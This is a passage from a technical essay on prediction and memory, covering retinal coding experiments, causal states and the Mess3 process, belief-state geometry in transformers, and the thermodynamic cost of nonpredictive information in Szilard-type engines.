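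For this bar, an accurate, up-to-date estimate of position is already close to the best predictor, so the test can't easily distinguish a retina specialised for prediction from one that only reports where the bar is now. But even reporting the current position takes some prediction when the signal arrives late.

Studies of other animals have found similar results. *Maximally efficient prediction in the early fly visual system* (2021) found that, during evasive manoeuvres, a network of motion-sensitive neurons in the fly encodes nearly as much information as possible about the input it will receive 10 milliseconds later. In bullfrogs, however, *Synergy in the encoding of a moving bar by a retina* (Chen, Lin and Chen, 2020) found that only some ganglion cells were predictive.

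The brain can't compare spikes with the bar, so Palmer and colleagues also asked what a neuron could predict from spikes alone. Four ganglion cells have 16 possible responses in a frame, and there are 65,536 rules for sorting these into "fire" and "stay silent". The researchers tried every rule, using recordings made while the retina watched a film of swimming fish. The best rule kept on average 82% of the information that the four cells' responses carried about their next responses. A neuron could do nearly as well by adding up weighted inputs and firing above a threshold. When the researchers applied the same method to the moving bar, some of the resulting neurons responded to motion at constant speed, although the procedure made no reference to motion.

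### Does the retina signal surprise instead?

According to an older theory, efficient coding, the retina should not use spikes to send information the brain could already infer. In one version, confusingly called predictive coding, neurons remove the predictable part of the signal and send only the surprises. Salisbury and Palmer describe this as nearly the opposite of keeping predictive information. A neuron that signals surprise would respond often to pure visual noise, but its responses would not help predict the next moment. The two theories agree when a surprise marks a lasting change, because the surprise then carries a lot of information about what comes next.

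An ideal surprise code would also carry no information about its own future, since any predictable pattern in it would be redundant. Palmer and colleagues found that ganglion cells' responses to the fish film carried information about their own future for hundreds of milliseconds. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes*, from 2024, likewise reports redundancy in the retina's responses to natural scenes, although the simple form of efficient coding predicts that the retina should remove it.

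The best evidence that the retina encodes surprise comes from Despotović, Joffrois and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding surprise by retinal ganglion cells*. They showed random sequences of dark flashes to the retina of the axolotl, another salamander. Each 120-millisecond time slot either contained a flash or did not. Many ganglion cells fire when a run of flashes stops, around when the next flash was due. The researchers defined the surprise of an event as −log p, where p is its probability given what came before. If a flash has a 90% chance of following another, a missing flash carries 3.3 bits of surprise and a further flash only 0.15.

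In the model, each cell has its own starting estimate of these probabilities and updates it from the last second or two. The model correctly predicted that the response to a missing flash would grow with the number of flashes before it. Models that used only the last one or two slots could not explain this growth, even with as many adjustable parameters per cell.

A predictive code would also produce some of these results. Silences in the experiment lasted nine slots on average, so the first missing flash was a good sign that more would be missing. But the cells' responses depended on the length of the preceding run of flashes, which didn't predict how long the silence would last. This favours the surprise explanation, unless the retina is adapted to surroundings where longer runs do predict the length of a silence. Despotović and colleagues analysed 48 of 114 recorded cells, chosen partly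 because they responded to missing flashes, so the result can't show that the retina as a whole signals surprise. The fitted expectations also differed from the true statistics of the flashes, and the cells showed little sign of learning those statistics over longer periods.

### Or does it compress the present image?

In *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026) compared prediction directly with compression. They trained networks of simulated spiking neurons on films of natural scenes, with a penalty for connections that would use a lot of energy. The networks had the same design, but some had to use recent spikes to reconstruct the current frame and others to predict a future one. The researchers then tested how well each network's activity could account for recordings of ganglion cells in macaques, marmosets, mice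 and salamanders.

In all five sets of recordings, a network trained to predict did better than the one trained on the current frame. The best networks predicted 56 to 128 milliseconds ahead, about long enough to cover delays in the eye and brain and the start of a fast movement. In the network trained to predict 128 milliseconds ahead, 16% of the units also responded to missing flashes, while the network trained on the current frame had no substantial responses of this kind. A system trained only to predict can therefore produce a response that looks like a signal of surprise.

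Taylor and colleagues did not measure how close the retina comes to the bottleneck curve, so their result supports prediction as a goal but does not show that the retina achieves it optimally. Their compression network is also only one version of efficient coding, and other versions better explain how ganglion cells divide up the visual field. The predictive network reproduced this division with gaps and overlaps. *Panoramic visual statistics shape retina-wide organization of receptive fields* lists further successes of efficient coding, including explaining the ratio of cells that respond to light to cells that respond to dark. Taylor and colleagues suggest training one network to both compress and predict.

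Researchers can calculate the bottleneck curve exactly for a bar whose motion follows known equations, but nobody can yet do this for every pixel of a natural scene. Salisbury and Palmer propose tracking objects in natural films and using their paths instead. They also suggest showing an animal's retina the motion typical of another species' habitat. A retina adapted to predict its own surroundings should do worse on the unfamiliar motion, even if that motion is just as predictable.

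## The memory needed to predict a three-state random process

The bottleneck curve ends where a memory holds all the information the past contains about the future. For simple random processes, researchers can calculate how much memory an agent needs to reach that point. This amount is often larger than the predictive information, and it can be infinite even for a process with only three hidden states.

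### Causal states

An agent watching a process that emits one symbol at a time does not have to remember every symbol to make the best predictions the full history allows. Two different pasts may give the same probabilities for everything that could follow, and the agent can then treat them as one without making its predictions worse. A causal state is a class of pasts that all give the same probabilities for the future.

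James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced causal states and the epsilon-machine in 1989. An epsilon-machine consists of a process's causal states and the probabilities of moving between them as each symbol arrives. The current causal state and the next symbol determine the next causal state, so an agent that remembers only the current state can update it without looking back at earlier symbols. The entropy of the causal states is the process's statistical complexity, the average number of bits this memory holds.

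Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal states are the unique smallest memory that predicts without loss. They are the smallest because no state of another memory that predicts without loss can mix pasts from two causal states, since a single forecast would then be wrong for at least one of them. Each state of the other memory therefore determines the causal state, so that memory must hold at least as many bits.

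### Why exact prediction stores more than it uses

In one example, a process emits 0s and 1s like a fair coin, except that every 0 is followed by a 1. Only the last symbol matters for prediction, so the process has two causal states. The last symbol is a 1 two thirds of the time and a 0 one third of the time, which gives a statistical complexity of 0.918 bits. The entropy rate, meaning the average uncertainty about the next symbol when the whole past is known, is 2/3 of a bit, because the next symbol is a fair toss after a 1 and certain after a 0. Without knowing the past, an agent has 0.918 bits of uncertainty about the next symbol. Knowing the whole past reduces this by 0.252 bits, which is the total predictive information.

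The agent therefore has to store 0.918 bits to obtain 0.252. The difference is the uncertainty about the causal state that would remain even if someone later saw the entire future:

statistical complexity − predictive information = H(causal state | future).

If the next symbol is a 0, the last one must have been a 1. But if the next symbol is a 1, as it is two thirds of the time, the last one is equally likely to have been a 0 or a 1, and later symbols can't show which it was. This leaves an average of 2/3 of a bit of uncertainty about the last symbol. The agent stores whether that symbol was a 0 or a 1, even though the difference usually turns out not to matter, because it can't know in advance when it will.

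The Even Process has the same statistical complexity, 0.918 bits, but all of it is predictive. It also produces 0s and 1s, but the 1s always come in runs of even length. After a 0 or a completed pair of 1s, the next symbol is a fair coin toss. The agent has to remember only whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. The number of 1s still to come before the next 0 is even or odd to match, so the future always reveals which it was.

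One bit of the right kind captures all the predictive information. An agent that stored recent symbols instead would do much worse, because it couldn't tell from a long run of 1s whether the count was even unless its record went back to the start of the run. Marzen and Crutchfield (2014), in *Circumventing the Curse of Dimensionality in Prediction*, calculated that the last eight symbols and the next eight share only about 90% of the predictive information.

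### Three hidden states, infinitely many beliefs

The agent can never work out exactly which state a process called Mess3 is in, whereas it eventually can in both of these examples. Mess3 has three hidden states, A, B and C, and emits the letters A, B and C. In the version used below, it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 at each step and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching its new state with probability 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

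An observer who knows these numbers but sees only the letters can hold a belief state, a probability for each hidden state. If p is the current probability of some state, the observer first allows for the possible move, which changes p to 0.05 + 0.85p. The observer then multiplies the result by 0.85 if the new letter matches that state and by 0.075 if it does not, and rescales the three results so that they add up to 1. This gives the following beliefs:

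| Letters seen | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| BA | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |
| ABA | 0.860 | 0.119 | 0.020 |

If the observer assigns probability p to state A, the next letter will be an A with probability 0.114 + 0.659p. Any two different beliefs therefore lead to different forecasts, so each belief is a separate causal state. No letter identifies the hidden state for certain, so older letters always have some influence on the belief. The 59,049 possible records of ten letters generally lead to different beliefs.

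We can plot each belief as a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about A, B and C. Seeing an A maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy near corner A, and the other letters do the same at their own corners. Each further letter shrinks all three copies again, so the beliefs form a fractal, a set with similar structure at ever smaller scales.

Jurgens and Crutchfield (2021) report in *Divergent Predictive States* that exact prediction of a process with finitely many hidden states generally requires infinitely many causal states. A computer with a source of randomness can imitate Mess3 with three memory states, but an exact predictor needs an unlimited number of bits. The predictive information can't exceed log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, because the past affects the future only through the hidden state. Nearly all of an exact predictor's memory would therefore store distinctions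 that future observations could never confirm.

### What each saved bit costs

An agent with finite memory must merge beliefs that lead to different futures, and it loses least by merging those whose futures are nearly alike. The merged classes are called lossy causal states. Crutchfield and Ellison (2007) derived them in *Optimal Causal Inference* from the information bottleneck, with the future as the relevant variable. They proved that the method recovers the exact causal states as the penalty on memory falls to zero.

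For Mess3, we can work out what an agent gives up at several sizes of memory:

| What the agent remembers | Memory states | Bits of memory | Uncertainty about the next letter (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1.585 |
| The last letter | 3 | 1.58 | 1.237 |
| The last two letters | 9 | 2.82 | 1.173 |
| The last three letters, merged into nine groups | 9 | 2.54 | 1.159 |
| The last three letters | 27 | 4.00 | 1.151 |

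The nine groups come from comparing forecasts. If the latest letter appears at least twice in the last three, as in ABB or BAB, that letter has a 68–76% chance of coming next, so these records can share a group if they have the same latest letter. The agent sorts the remaining records by their last two letters. This grouping takes less memory and predicts more accurately than storing the last two letters exactly. Compared with storing all three letters, it saves 1.45 bits of memory and adds less than 0.01 bits of uncertainty. If the agent stores only the latest letter, forgetting it saves about as much memory but adds 0.35 bits of uncertainty.

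However, an agent that remembers only which of these nine groups it is in can't always work out the next group. Suppose it knows only that B was the latest letter and appeared at least twice, and it then sees an A. The last three letters might now be BBA or ABA, which belong to different groups. This problem never arises with exact causal states. Marzen and Crutchfield therefore distinguish a lossy summary of the past from a lossy machine, which must also be able to update itself. An agent that can't keep a record of past letters needs at least as much memory as the summary, and may need more.

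In *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions*, Marzen and Crutchfield (2017) worked out how fast the memory must grow as the agent demands more accuracy. Their method divides the space of beliefs into small cells and remembers only which cell the current belief is in. The number of cells needed to keep the lost predictive information down to d grows no faster than

(1/d)^D,

where D is the fractal dimension of the set of beliefs. For two noisier versions of Mess3 they estimated D at about 1.8 and 1.9, where 2 would mean that the beliefs fill the triangle. Halving the loss then takes at most about 3.5 or 3.7 times as many cells, or just under two more bits. An agent that stores recent letters faces a similar formula, but with an exponent that can be arbitrarily large if old letters stay relevant for a long time. The dimension D can't exceed the number of hidden states.

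For some processes, a predictor loses one bit of predictive information for each bit of memory it saves. If a process repeats 0011 forever, an exact predictor needs two bits to know its place in the cycle, and Still and colleagues found that a predictor with one bit loses exactly one bit of predictive information. Marzen and Crutchfield showed in 2014 that the Even Process has the same one-for-one trade-off. When they used records of only two to five symbols, the trade-off wrongly appeared curved.

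The same problem probably affects another of Still and colleagues' examples, the random-random-XOR process. It emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Using three past symbols and two future ones, they found that a model a third of the full size keeps half the predictive information, and one 70% of the full size keeps 90%. But records this short share only 0.23 bits, because they rarely show where a group of three begins. A long past and a long future each reveal the position in the group and, if the present falls inside a group, the one bit that links the two sides. The memory and the predictive information are then both 2.25 bits, so removing a bit of memory loses a full bit of predictive information. A model can save memory with little loss of prediction only if it discards distinctions that the future is unlikely to reveal.

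An agent with limited memory also should not choose which states to keep only by how certain they make the next symbol. For a process with four causal states, derived from a chaotic map, Marzen and Crutchfield found that the best memory distinguishes one state before another that predicts the next symbol with more certainty. The state distinguished first is more informative about the longer future.

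### Belief states in a small transformer

Engineers do not specify which distinctions a neural network should keep when they train it to predict, so the question is whether it learns the belief states by itself. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gave the first evidence from a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The researchers trained a small transformer only to predict the next letter in ten-letter sequences from Mess3, with the same probabilities as above.

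At each position in a sequence, the network's internal state is a list of 64 numbers, a. The researchers calculated the correct belief b for every possible input and used linear regression to find the matrix W and the constants c that make Wa + c as close to b as possible. The plotted values of Wa + c formed the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it remained when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

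Linear decodability shows that the information is present and that a weighted sum can extract it, but not that the network uses it or computed it by updating beliefs. For Mess3, the next-letter probabilities are an invertible linear function of the belief, so any network that holds the correct probabilities in linear form will pass the test, even if it represents nothing else.

Shai and colleagues addressed this by training another transformer on the random-random-XOR process, which has 36 belief states, many with identical forecasts for the next symbol. No single layer of the network contained the full geometry, but the layers together did. Distances between beliefs in the network's representation closely matched the true distances (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but matched differences in the next-symbol forecast much less well (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept distinctions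 that did not affect its next forecast but could affect later ones, which is better evidence than the fractal. This geometry resulted from training and is not required for perfect prediction, since someone has built a transformer by hand that predicts this process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly.

Unlike a bacterium, which is short of memory, a transformer can also look back at every letter in its context, so it doesn't need to compress the past into a single belief. It is limited instead by how much it can compute in a fixed number of layers.

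### How a finite network approximates the fractal

Exact updating is sequential because each belief depends on the one before, but a transformer's attention mechanism combines information from all earlier letters in parallel. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) examines how attention does this in one-layer transformers trained on Mess3. Attention starts from equal probabilities and adds a separate correction for each letter, calculated as though that letter were the only evidence. A letter n steps back gets a weight of about (1 − 3x)^n, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other states. With x = 0.05, each step back reduces the weight by 15%.

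Adding corrections gives a different result from updating a belief. For example, after a long run of As, the sum can exceed 1, so it can't be a probability. The intermediate results form a fractal, as the correct beliefs do, but it has the wrong shape. The next part of the network, which processes each position separately, then stretches and compresses this fractal into nearly the right shape.

If x is above one third, 1 − 3x is negative, so a letter's influence should change sign with each step back. Attention weights can't be negative, so this account implies that a network with only one attention unit should predict worse in this case, and it did. Networks with two units solved the problem by using one for positive corrections and the other for negative ones.

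More training improves the approximation, but apparently only up to a point. Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, trained 16 transformers on Mess3 for ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. The error in the decoded beliefs and the excess prediction error both fell roughly as a power of the training time. In one network trained for a hundred times as long, the error in the beliefs eventually rose again and then began to level off. A finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs, so Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network settles on a nearby approximation and happens to pass closer to the exact beliefs on the way. The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the measurements in detail. The experiment also can't show that better beliefs cause better predictions, since the two improve together.

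### Large language models and interventions

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models. They gave each model 20,000-letter sequences from 40 hidden Markov processes that it had not been trained on, most of them newly designed. The largest model, Qwen3.5-9B, came to predict four representative processes about as well as a predictor that uses the last 4 to 11 letters. Linear regression recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

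Those high values are weaker evidence than they look, because the models' internal states have thousands of dimensions and regression can find apparent structure in so many numbers. In three of the four families of processes, regression did surprisingly well even on control sequences in which each letter depended on at most the previous one. The margin by which it did better on the true sequences than on such controls is better evidence, and that margin varied between processes roughly as the theory predicts. In two of the families, the models' internal states also gave better estimates of the beliefs than the exact next-letter probabilities.

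To test whether the models use this information, Balcells and colleagues replaced the part of the internal state that encodes the belief with the code for a different belief. The model's forecast shifted towards the one implied by the new belief. This is the strongest evidence so far that the representation matters for prediction, but the next-letter forecast is part of the belief, so the intervention may have worked through that part alone. They therefore also changed beliefs in ways that leave the next-letter forecast the same. They could still detect the change in later layers, but they have not established whether it affects the model's predictions of later letters.

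According to Shai and colleagues, the belief state for a realistic board game would have more dimensions than the network's internal state. If a network represents such beliefs at all, it must compress them, and nobody yet knows which distinctions it drops.

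## The energy cost of memory in a one-particle engine

An exact predictor of Mess3 fills most of its memory with distinctions that later observations never confirm. These distinctions take up space and waste energy. The simplest way to see how much energy they waste is to consider an imaginary engine that the physicist Leo Szilard described in 1929, which has a single gas particle and needs one bit of memory.

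### What a bit costs and what it returns

Szilard's engine is a box containing one particle, in surroundings at temperature T. An observer slides a partition into the middle, finds out which half the particle is in, and attaches a weight to the partition. The particle then pushes the partition into the empty half and lifts the weight. A single particle with a volume V to move in exerts a pressure kT/V, where k is Boltzmann's constant. As its volume doubles, the work it does is therefore at most

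∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. The energy comes from the surroundings, as heat. The observer can then remove the partition and start again.

This does not break the second law of thermodynamics, which rules out any machine that runs in a cycle and does nothing but turn heat from surroundings at one temperature into work. The observer also has to do work to store the result of the measurement, which must stay in memory until the engine's particle has finished pushing. Still and Daimer (2021), in *Partially Observable Szilárd Engines*, model this memory as a second one-particle box. To record "left", the observer compresses the memory's particle into the left half, which takes at least kT ln 2 of work. At the end of the cycle, the memory's particle spreads out again without doing any work. The engine's work output is therefore at most equal to the work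 used to store the measurement.

Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that this energy is needed to erase a memory. Resetting a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 removes one bit of entropy from the memory, so at least kT ln 2 of heat must flow into the surroundings. Still and Daimer show that one can design the cycle to require this energy at either the recording or the erasing stage, with the same total.

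A record that is sometimes wrong returns less. Suppose it names the wrong half with probability q. An observer who moved the partition all the way would sometimes be crushing the particle into no space at all, which would take unlimited work. The best policy is to stop when a fraction q of the box is left, and the average work is then

kT ln 2 · [1 − h(q)],

where h is the same entropy function as for coin tosses. With 11% errors, the engine does half as much work. The bracket is the mutual information between the record and the particle's true side, so each bit of information returns at most kT ln 2.

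### Storing more than the engine can use

*Thermodynamic cost and benefit of data representations* (Still, 2017) gives the example of an observer who records which third of the box the particle is in. The memory holds log₂ 3, or 1.585, bits and takes at least 1.585 kT ln 2 of work to set. If the particle is in the left or right third, the observer knows which half is empty and can extract kT ln 2 of work. If it is in the middle third, the observer doesn't know which half is empty and can extract nothing. On average, only 0.667 bits are usable, so the engine loses at least 0.918 bits' worth of work, about 2.6 × 10⁻²¹ joules, in every cycle.

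Still's formulas give the same comparison for other numbers of equal regions:

| Regions | Bits stored | Bits usable | Bits' worth of work lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.585 | 0.667 | 0.918 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.32 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 1 | 5.64 |

Recording the particle's position as one of three regions takes more memory than recording it as one of two, but returns less work because one of the three straddles the partition. An observer can also avoid waste by recording nothing, so avoiding waste is not in itself a reason to have a memory.

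Susanne Still proved a general version of this result for engines that run at one temperature. Making a record releases at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit stored, and using the record absorbs at most kT ln 2 for each relevant bit. The engine therefore loses at least kT ln 2 for every irrelevant bit in its memory.

### Why nonpredictive information wastes energy

Szilard's partition stays where it is while the observer reacts, but most surroundings keep changing. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, considered any system that is in contact with surroundings at temperature T and is driven by a changing signal. At time t the signal is x_t, the system is in state s_t, and its energy E depends on both. First the signal jumps to x_{t+1} while the system stays in state s_t. Then the system moves to a new state and exchanges heat with its surroundings. The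 signal does work only in the first step, and on average this is

W = ⟨E(s_t, x_{t+1})⟩ − ⟨E(s_t, x_t)⟩,

where the angle brackets denote averages.

Not all of this work is lost, because the system could still do some work in return. The free energy,

F = ⟨E⟩ − kT ln 2 · H(s|x),

keeps track of how much. It falls as H(s|x), the uncertainty about the system's state given the signal, rises. As in Szilard's box, the less one knows about the state, the less work one can extract.

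The dissipated work is W minus the rise in free energy. The jump changes the average energy by exactly W, so the energy terms cancel, leaving

W_diss = kT ln 2 · [H(s_t|x_{t+1}) − H(s_t|x_t)].

Each of these uncertainties equals H(s_t) minus a mutual information, so

W_diss = kT ln 2 · [I(s_t;x_t) − I(s_t;x_{t+1})].

The first term in the bracket is the system's memory of the current signal and the second is its power to predict the next one. The difference is the nonpredictive information. (With information in natural units instead of bits, the factor is simply kT.)

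For example, suppose a signal has two equally common values and switches between them 11% of the time, and the system's state almost always matches the current value. The memory is then about 1 bit and the predictive power about half a bit, so each jump dissipates about half of kT ln 2. If the signal never switched, the jumps would dissipate nothing.

The system also dissipates energy in the second step, as it relaxes towards equilibrium. The nonpredictive information is therefore only a lower bound on the total dissipation over a whole run. Still and colleagues also use the nonpredictive information to tighten Landauer's limit. In their version, the heat released is at least kT ln 2 times the sum of the bits erased and the nonpredictive bits.

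The signal can follow any random process, and the system needs no information about which one. But the system must start in equilibrium and respond only to the current signal and its own present state. Most importantly, it must not influence the signal. If it did, whatever produces the signal could use information about the system, as Szilard's observer does, and the formula would omit the energy that information requires. The theorem compares only the current signal with the next one, so it doesn't cover longer forecasts. It implies that a system with some memory can be maximally efficient only if that memory is predictive. It doesn't require a system with no memory to predict, since such a system has no nonpredictive information.

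Garner (2021), in *The fundamental thermodynamic bounds on finite models*, derived the same bound in a different way for machines that read a sequence piece by piece, and also studied machines that write one. Suppose a machine has to print 0s and 1s so that each symbol differs from the last 11% of the time. If it stores the last symbol it printed, which is the causal state, Garner's formula gives a loss of about half of kT ln 2 per symbol. This loss occurs because the machine has to discard the stored symbol, and the next symbol only partly reveals what it was. If the machine instead generates each symbol one step early and stores it until printing, it loses nothing, because the tape already holds a copy of what it discards. Both methods need one bit of memory. For some other sequences, avoiding the loss requires a longer buffer, which takes more memory than storing the causal state.

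### A divider at an angle

In Szilard's original engine, the observer can see everything that matters. Still and Daimer changed this by inserting the divider at an angle and letting the observer measure only the particle's horizontal position. Near the side walls, that position determines which side of the divider is empty. In a region between them, it gives only a probability, and measuring it more precisely would not help.

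When the divider runs from corner to corner, this region fills the whole box. Even an exact measurement of the particle's horizontal position then gives only 0.28 bits about which side is empty. An observer who records only whether the particle is in the left or right half stores 1 bit, but less than 0.19 bits of it are usable, because the observer is wrong about the empty side a quarter of the time.

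At a single temperature, any such record would lose energy, so the best memory stores nothing. Still and Daimer therefore let the observer make the record at temperature T and extract work at a higher temperature T′. If M is the memory, X the position and U the side that is empty, the net work is at most

k ln 2 · [T′ I(M;U) − T I(M;X)].

The most efficient memory is the one that maximises this, or equivalently minimises

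I(M;X) − (T′/T) I(M;U).

This is the information bottleneck, with the temperature ratio in place of β, the number that set how much memory an agent would use for one relevant bit. That number now has a physical meaning, and the derivation doesn't require assuming that relevant information is worth keeping. For the corner-to-corner divider, the best memory is empty until T′ is three times T. When T′ is thirteen times T, the best memory stores about 1.2 bits and the engine's net output is about 1.7 kT ln 2 per cycle, compared with 1.45 kT ln 2 for a clean split into left and right.

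The best memories are probabilistic, so the same position can lead to different records. Daimer and Still (2023), in *The physical observer in a Szilárd engine with uncertainty*, studied a simpler engine that makes the reason easier to see. Near the walls, the particle's position reveals with certainty which side is empty, but in a middle region it reveals nothing about this. Suppose this region is a third of the box. A memory that records which half of the box the particle is in stores 1 bit, of which 0.35 bits are usable. The observer could instead let a coin toss decide the record whenever the particle is in the middle third. The usable information stays the same, because any record made there is a guess, but the memory now holds only 0.67 bits about the position and takes a third less energy to set.

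The coin toss itself need not use any energy. In Still and Daimer's design, the observer sets the memory by inserting a partition into the memory box and moving it to a fixed final position in the middle. To record a coin toss, the observer inserts the partition in the middle and leaves it there, which takes no work. The memory's particle is then equally likely to be on either side.

### When an efficient agent should forget

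Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, asked what happens if the agent does influence what it observes. In each round, the environment gives the agent a physical carrier with a symbol on it, the percept. The agent replaces this with another symbol, its action, and returns the carrier. The next percept may depend on that action. The agent extracts work by turning a symbol it could predict into one it can't, much as Szilard's observer lets a particle of known position spread through the box. In units of kT ln 2, the average work per round is at most

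H(action|memory) − H(percept|memory).

The highest rate that any agent could achieve is the environment's work capacity.

If the environment ignores the agent's actions, an efficient agent should choose them at random and forget them, and should remember whatever helps it predict the percepts. It can do both. Suppose the percepts are like fair coin tosses except that every 1 is followed by a 0. An agent that remembers the last percept can extract a third of kT ln 2 per round, compared with 0.08 kT ln 2 for an agent without memory.

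If the percepts depend on the actions, the agent often has to remember its last action to predict the next percept. Remembering it reduces the agent's uncertainty about the percept, which increases the work, but also reduces its uncertainty about the action, which decreases the work. In the simplest example, action 0 always leads to percept 0, and action 1 leads to percept 0 or 1 with equal probability. An agent that remembers its action has no uncertainty about it, so it cannot extract net work. An agent that has no memory and chooses action 0 about 71% of the time has 0.87 bits of uncertainty about its action and 0.60 bits about the percept. The difference of 0.27 bits lets it extract 0.27 kT ln 2 of work per round, which is the work capacity of this environment.

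Fiderer and colleagues conclude that predictive agents are generally inefficient when actions affect percepts. They prove only that in some environments no agent can be both predictive and efficient. Their evidence for a wider pattern comes from numerical work on one family of environments, in which a parameter r sets how strongly actions influence percepts. For r between 0 and 1, the best agents they found remembered only some of what would help them predict, and extracted more work than predictive agents could. At r = 1, where the agent has the most control, predictive agents were efficient again.

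The word "generally" therefore goes beyond what they have proved, although the conflict should arise whenever an agent must remember its own actions to predict well. The conflict also concerns only work that the agent extracts from the symbols themselves. An animal that forgot what it had just done would probably lose far more energy by missing food than it could save by giving off less heat.

### A sensor that predicts better by lagging

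Even a sensor that has no influence on its signal may predict better by dissipating more. Becker, Mugler and ten Wolde (2013), in *Prediction and Dissipation in Biochemical Sensing*, modelled receptors that bind a chemical whose supply rises and falls in a regular cycle. Receptors that react very fast follow the signal closely and dissipate almost nothing. Slower receptors lag behind it and dissipate most when the lag is an eighth of a cycle. Fast receptors are best at tracking the current supply and predicting the near future, which agrees with the theorem of Still and colleagues. But for some forecasts more than about a fifth of a cycle ahead, slower receptors that dissipate more predict better.

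The signal passes through the same level once on the way up and once on the way down, and a fast receptor is in the same state both times. A receptor that lags by an eighth of a cycle reflects the level an eighth of a cycle ago. Three eighths of a cycle from now, half a cycle will have passed since that earlier moment, and the signal will be equally far on the other side of its average. The lagging receptor's state therefore predicts that later level without ambiguity. The lag, rather than the dissipation that accompanies it, improves the prediction.

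Becker and colleagues found the same effect with some irregular signals. They did not find it when the signal's future depended only on its present value, because a lagging sensor then gives no extra information about the future. They suggest that sea urchin sperm may benefit from the effect. A sperm cell swims in a helix, so the concentration it senses oscillates about once a second, and its motor responds 0.4 of a cycle after each peak.

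### Laboratory engines, computers and brains

Physicists have built real versions of Szilard's engine. In *Experimental Realizations of Information Engines*, Goerlich, Hoek and colleagues (2025) describe engines that use a single electron hopping between two metal islands, a strand of DNA that folds and unfolds, or a microscopic bead held by light. In each case a controller detects the system's state, traps the system in it, and then releases it slowly so that its random thermal jumps do work. According to Still and Daimer, such experiments show that engines can reach the limit of kT ln 2 per bit. But in most of the engines, the work turns back into heat instead of being used. Researchers also usually calculate efficiency by assuming that erasing the memory takes only Landauer's minimum energy, which practical engines rarely achieve.

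A few engines do deliver usable work. In *Piston-Like Information Engine I* (2025), a controller tracks microscopic beads in a liquid and moves a wall inwards whenever the strip next to the wall is empty. The compressed beads can then do mechanical work by pushing the wall back out.

A better model of the particle can also help an engine extract more work. Large measurement errors can stop an engine from extracting any work, but Goerlich and colleagues report that one team restored the output by using past measurements to estimate the current state. *Extracting work from hidden degrees of freedom* (2026) describes an experiment that uses memory held in the surroundings. Under some conditions, it extracted more work than the energy stored in the observable part of the system.

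Computers are much further from the limit. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives energy figures for chips, and puts the brain at 20 watts and about 10¹⁸ operations a second. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a less flattering range for the brain, which would still make it roughly 30 to 3,000 times as efficient as current AI hardware. Dividing these energies by 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules shows how far each is from the minimum for one bit:

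| Operation | Energy (joules) | Multiple of kT ln 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Brain operation, low estimate | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 7,000 |
| Brain operation, higher estimates | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 70,000 to 7 million |
| 32-bit arithmetic on a chip | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 460 million |
| Fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 450 billion |

The comparison is rough, because one arithmetic operation changes many bits and nobody has settled what counts as an operation in a brain. Ribosomes, the molecular machines that build proteins, come much closer to Landauer's minimum. Fiderer and colleagues cite an estimate that ribosomes decode genetic instructions using no more than about ten times that minimum energy.

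The kT ln 2 lost per wasted bit may therefore be a noticeable share of the energy a ribosome uses, but it is negligible for a computer. Leaving a useless 64-bit number out of a model saves at most 64 kT ln 2 by reducing nonpredictive information, while not fetching that number from memory saves about seven billion times as much.

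## Coarse descriptions that need no finer detail: cellular automata

Leaving a detail out of a world model saves memory and energy only if the agent never has to look it up again. The agent therefore needs a coarse description that lets it work out the next coarse state from the current one alone. Many coarse descriptions don't allow this, including the nine groups of letter records for Mess3. Mathematicians have an exact test for when this is possible in Markov chains, which are random processes whose next state depends only on the current one. Physicists have also searched for such descriptions in cellular automata, artificial worlds simple enough to check case by case.

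### Merging the states of a chain

Consider a chain with three states and these probabilities for the next step:

| Current state | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

B and C behave differently, since the chain rarely stays in C. But both lead to A with probability 0.2, so an agent that cares only about when A occurs can merge them into one state, D. The merged chain moves from A to D with probability 0.5 and from D to A with probability 0.2. With those two probabilities, the agent can predict A as well as it could with the full table, however far ahead it looks.

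John Kemeny and Laurie Snell gave the general test in their 1960 textbook, *Finite Markov Chains*. A chain is strongly lumpable if, for any two groups of states, every state in the first has the same total probability of moving to the second. The groups then form a Markov chain of their own, with the same transition probabilities wherever the original chain starts.

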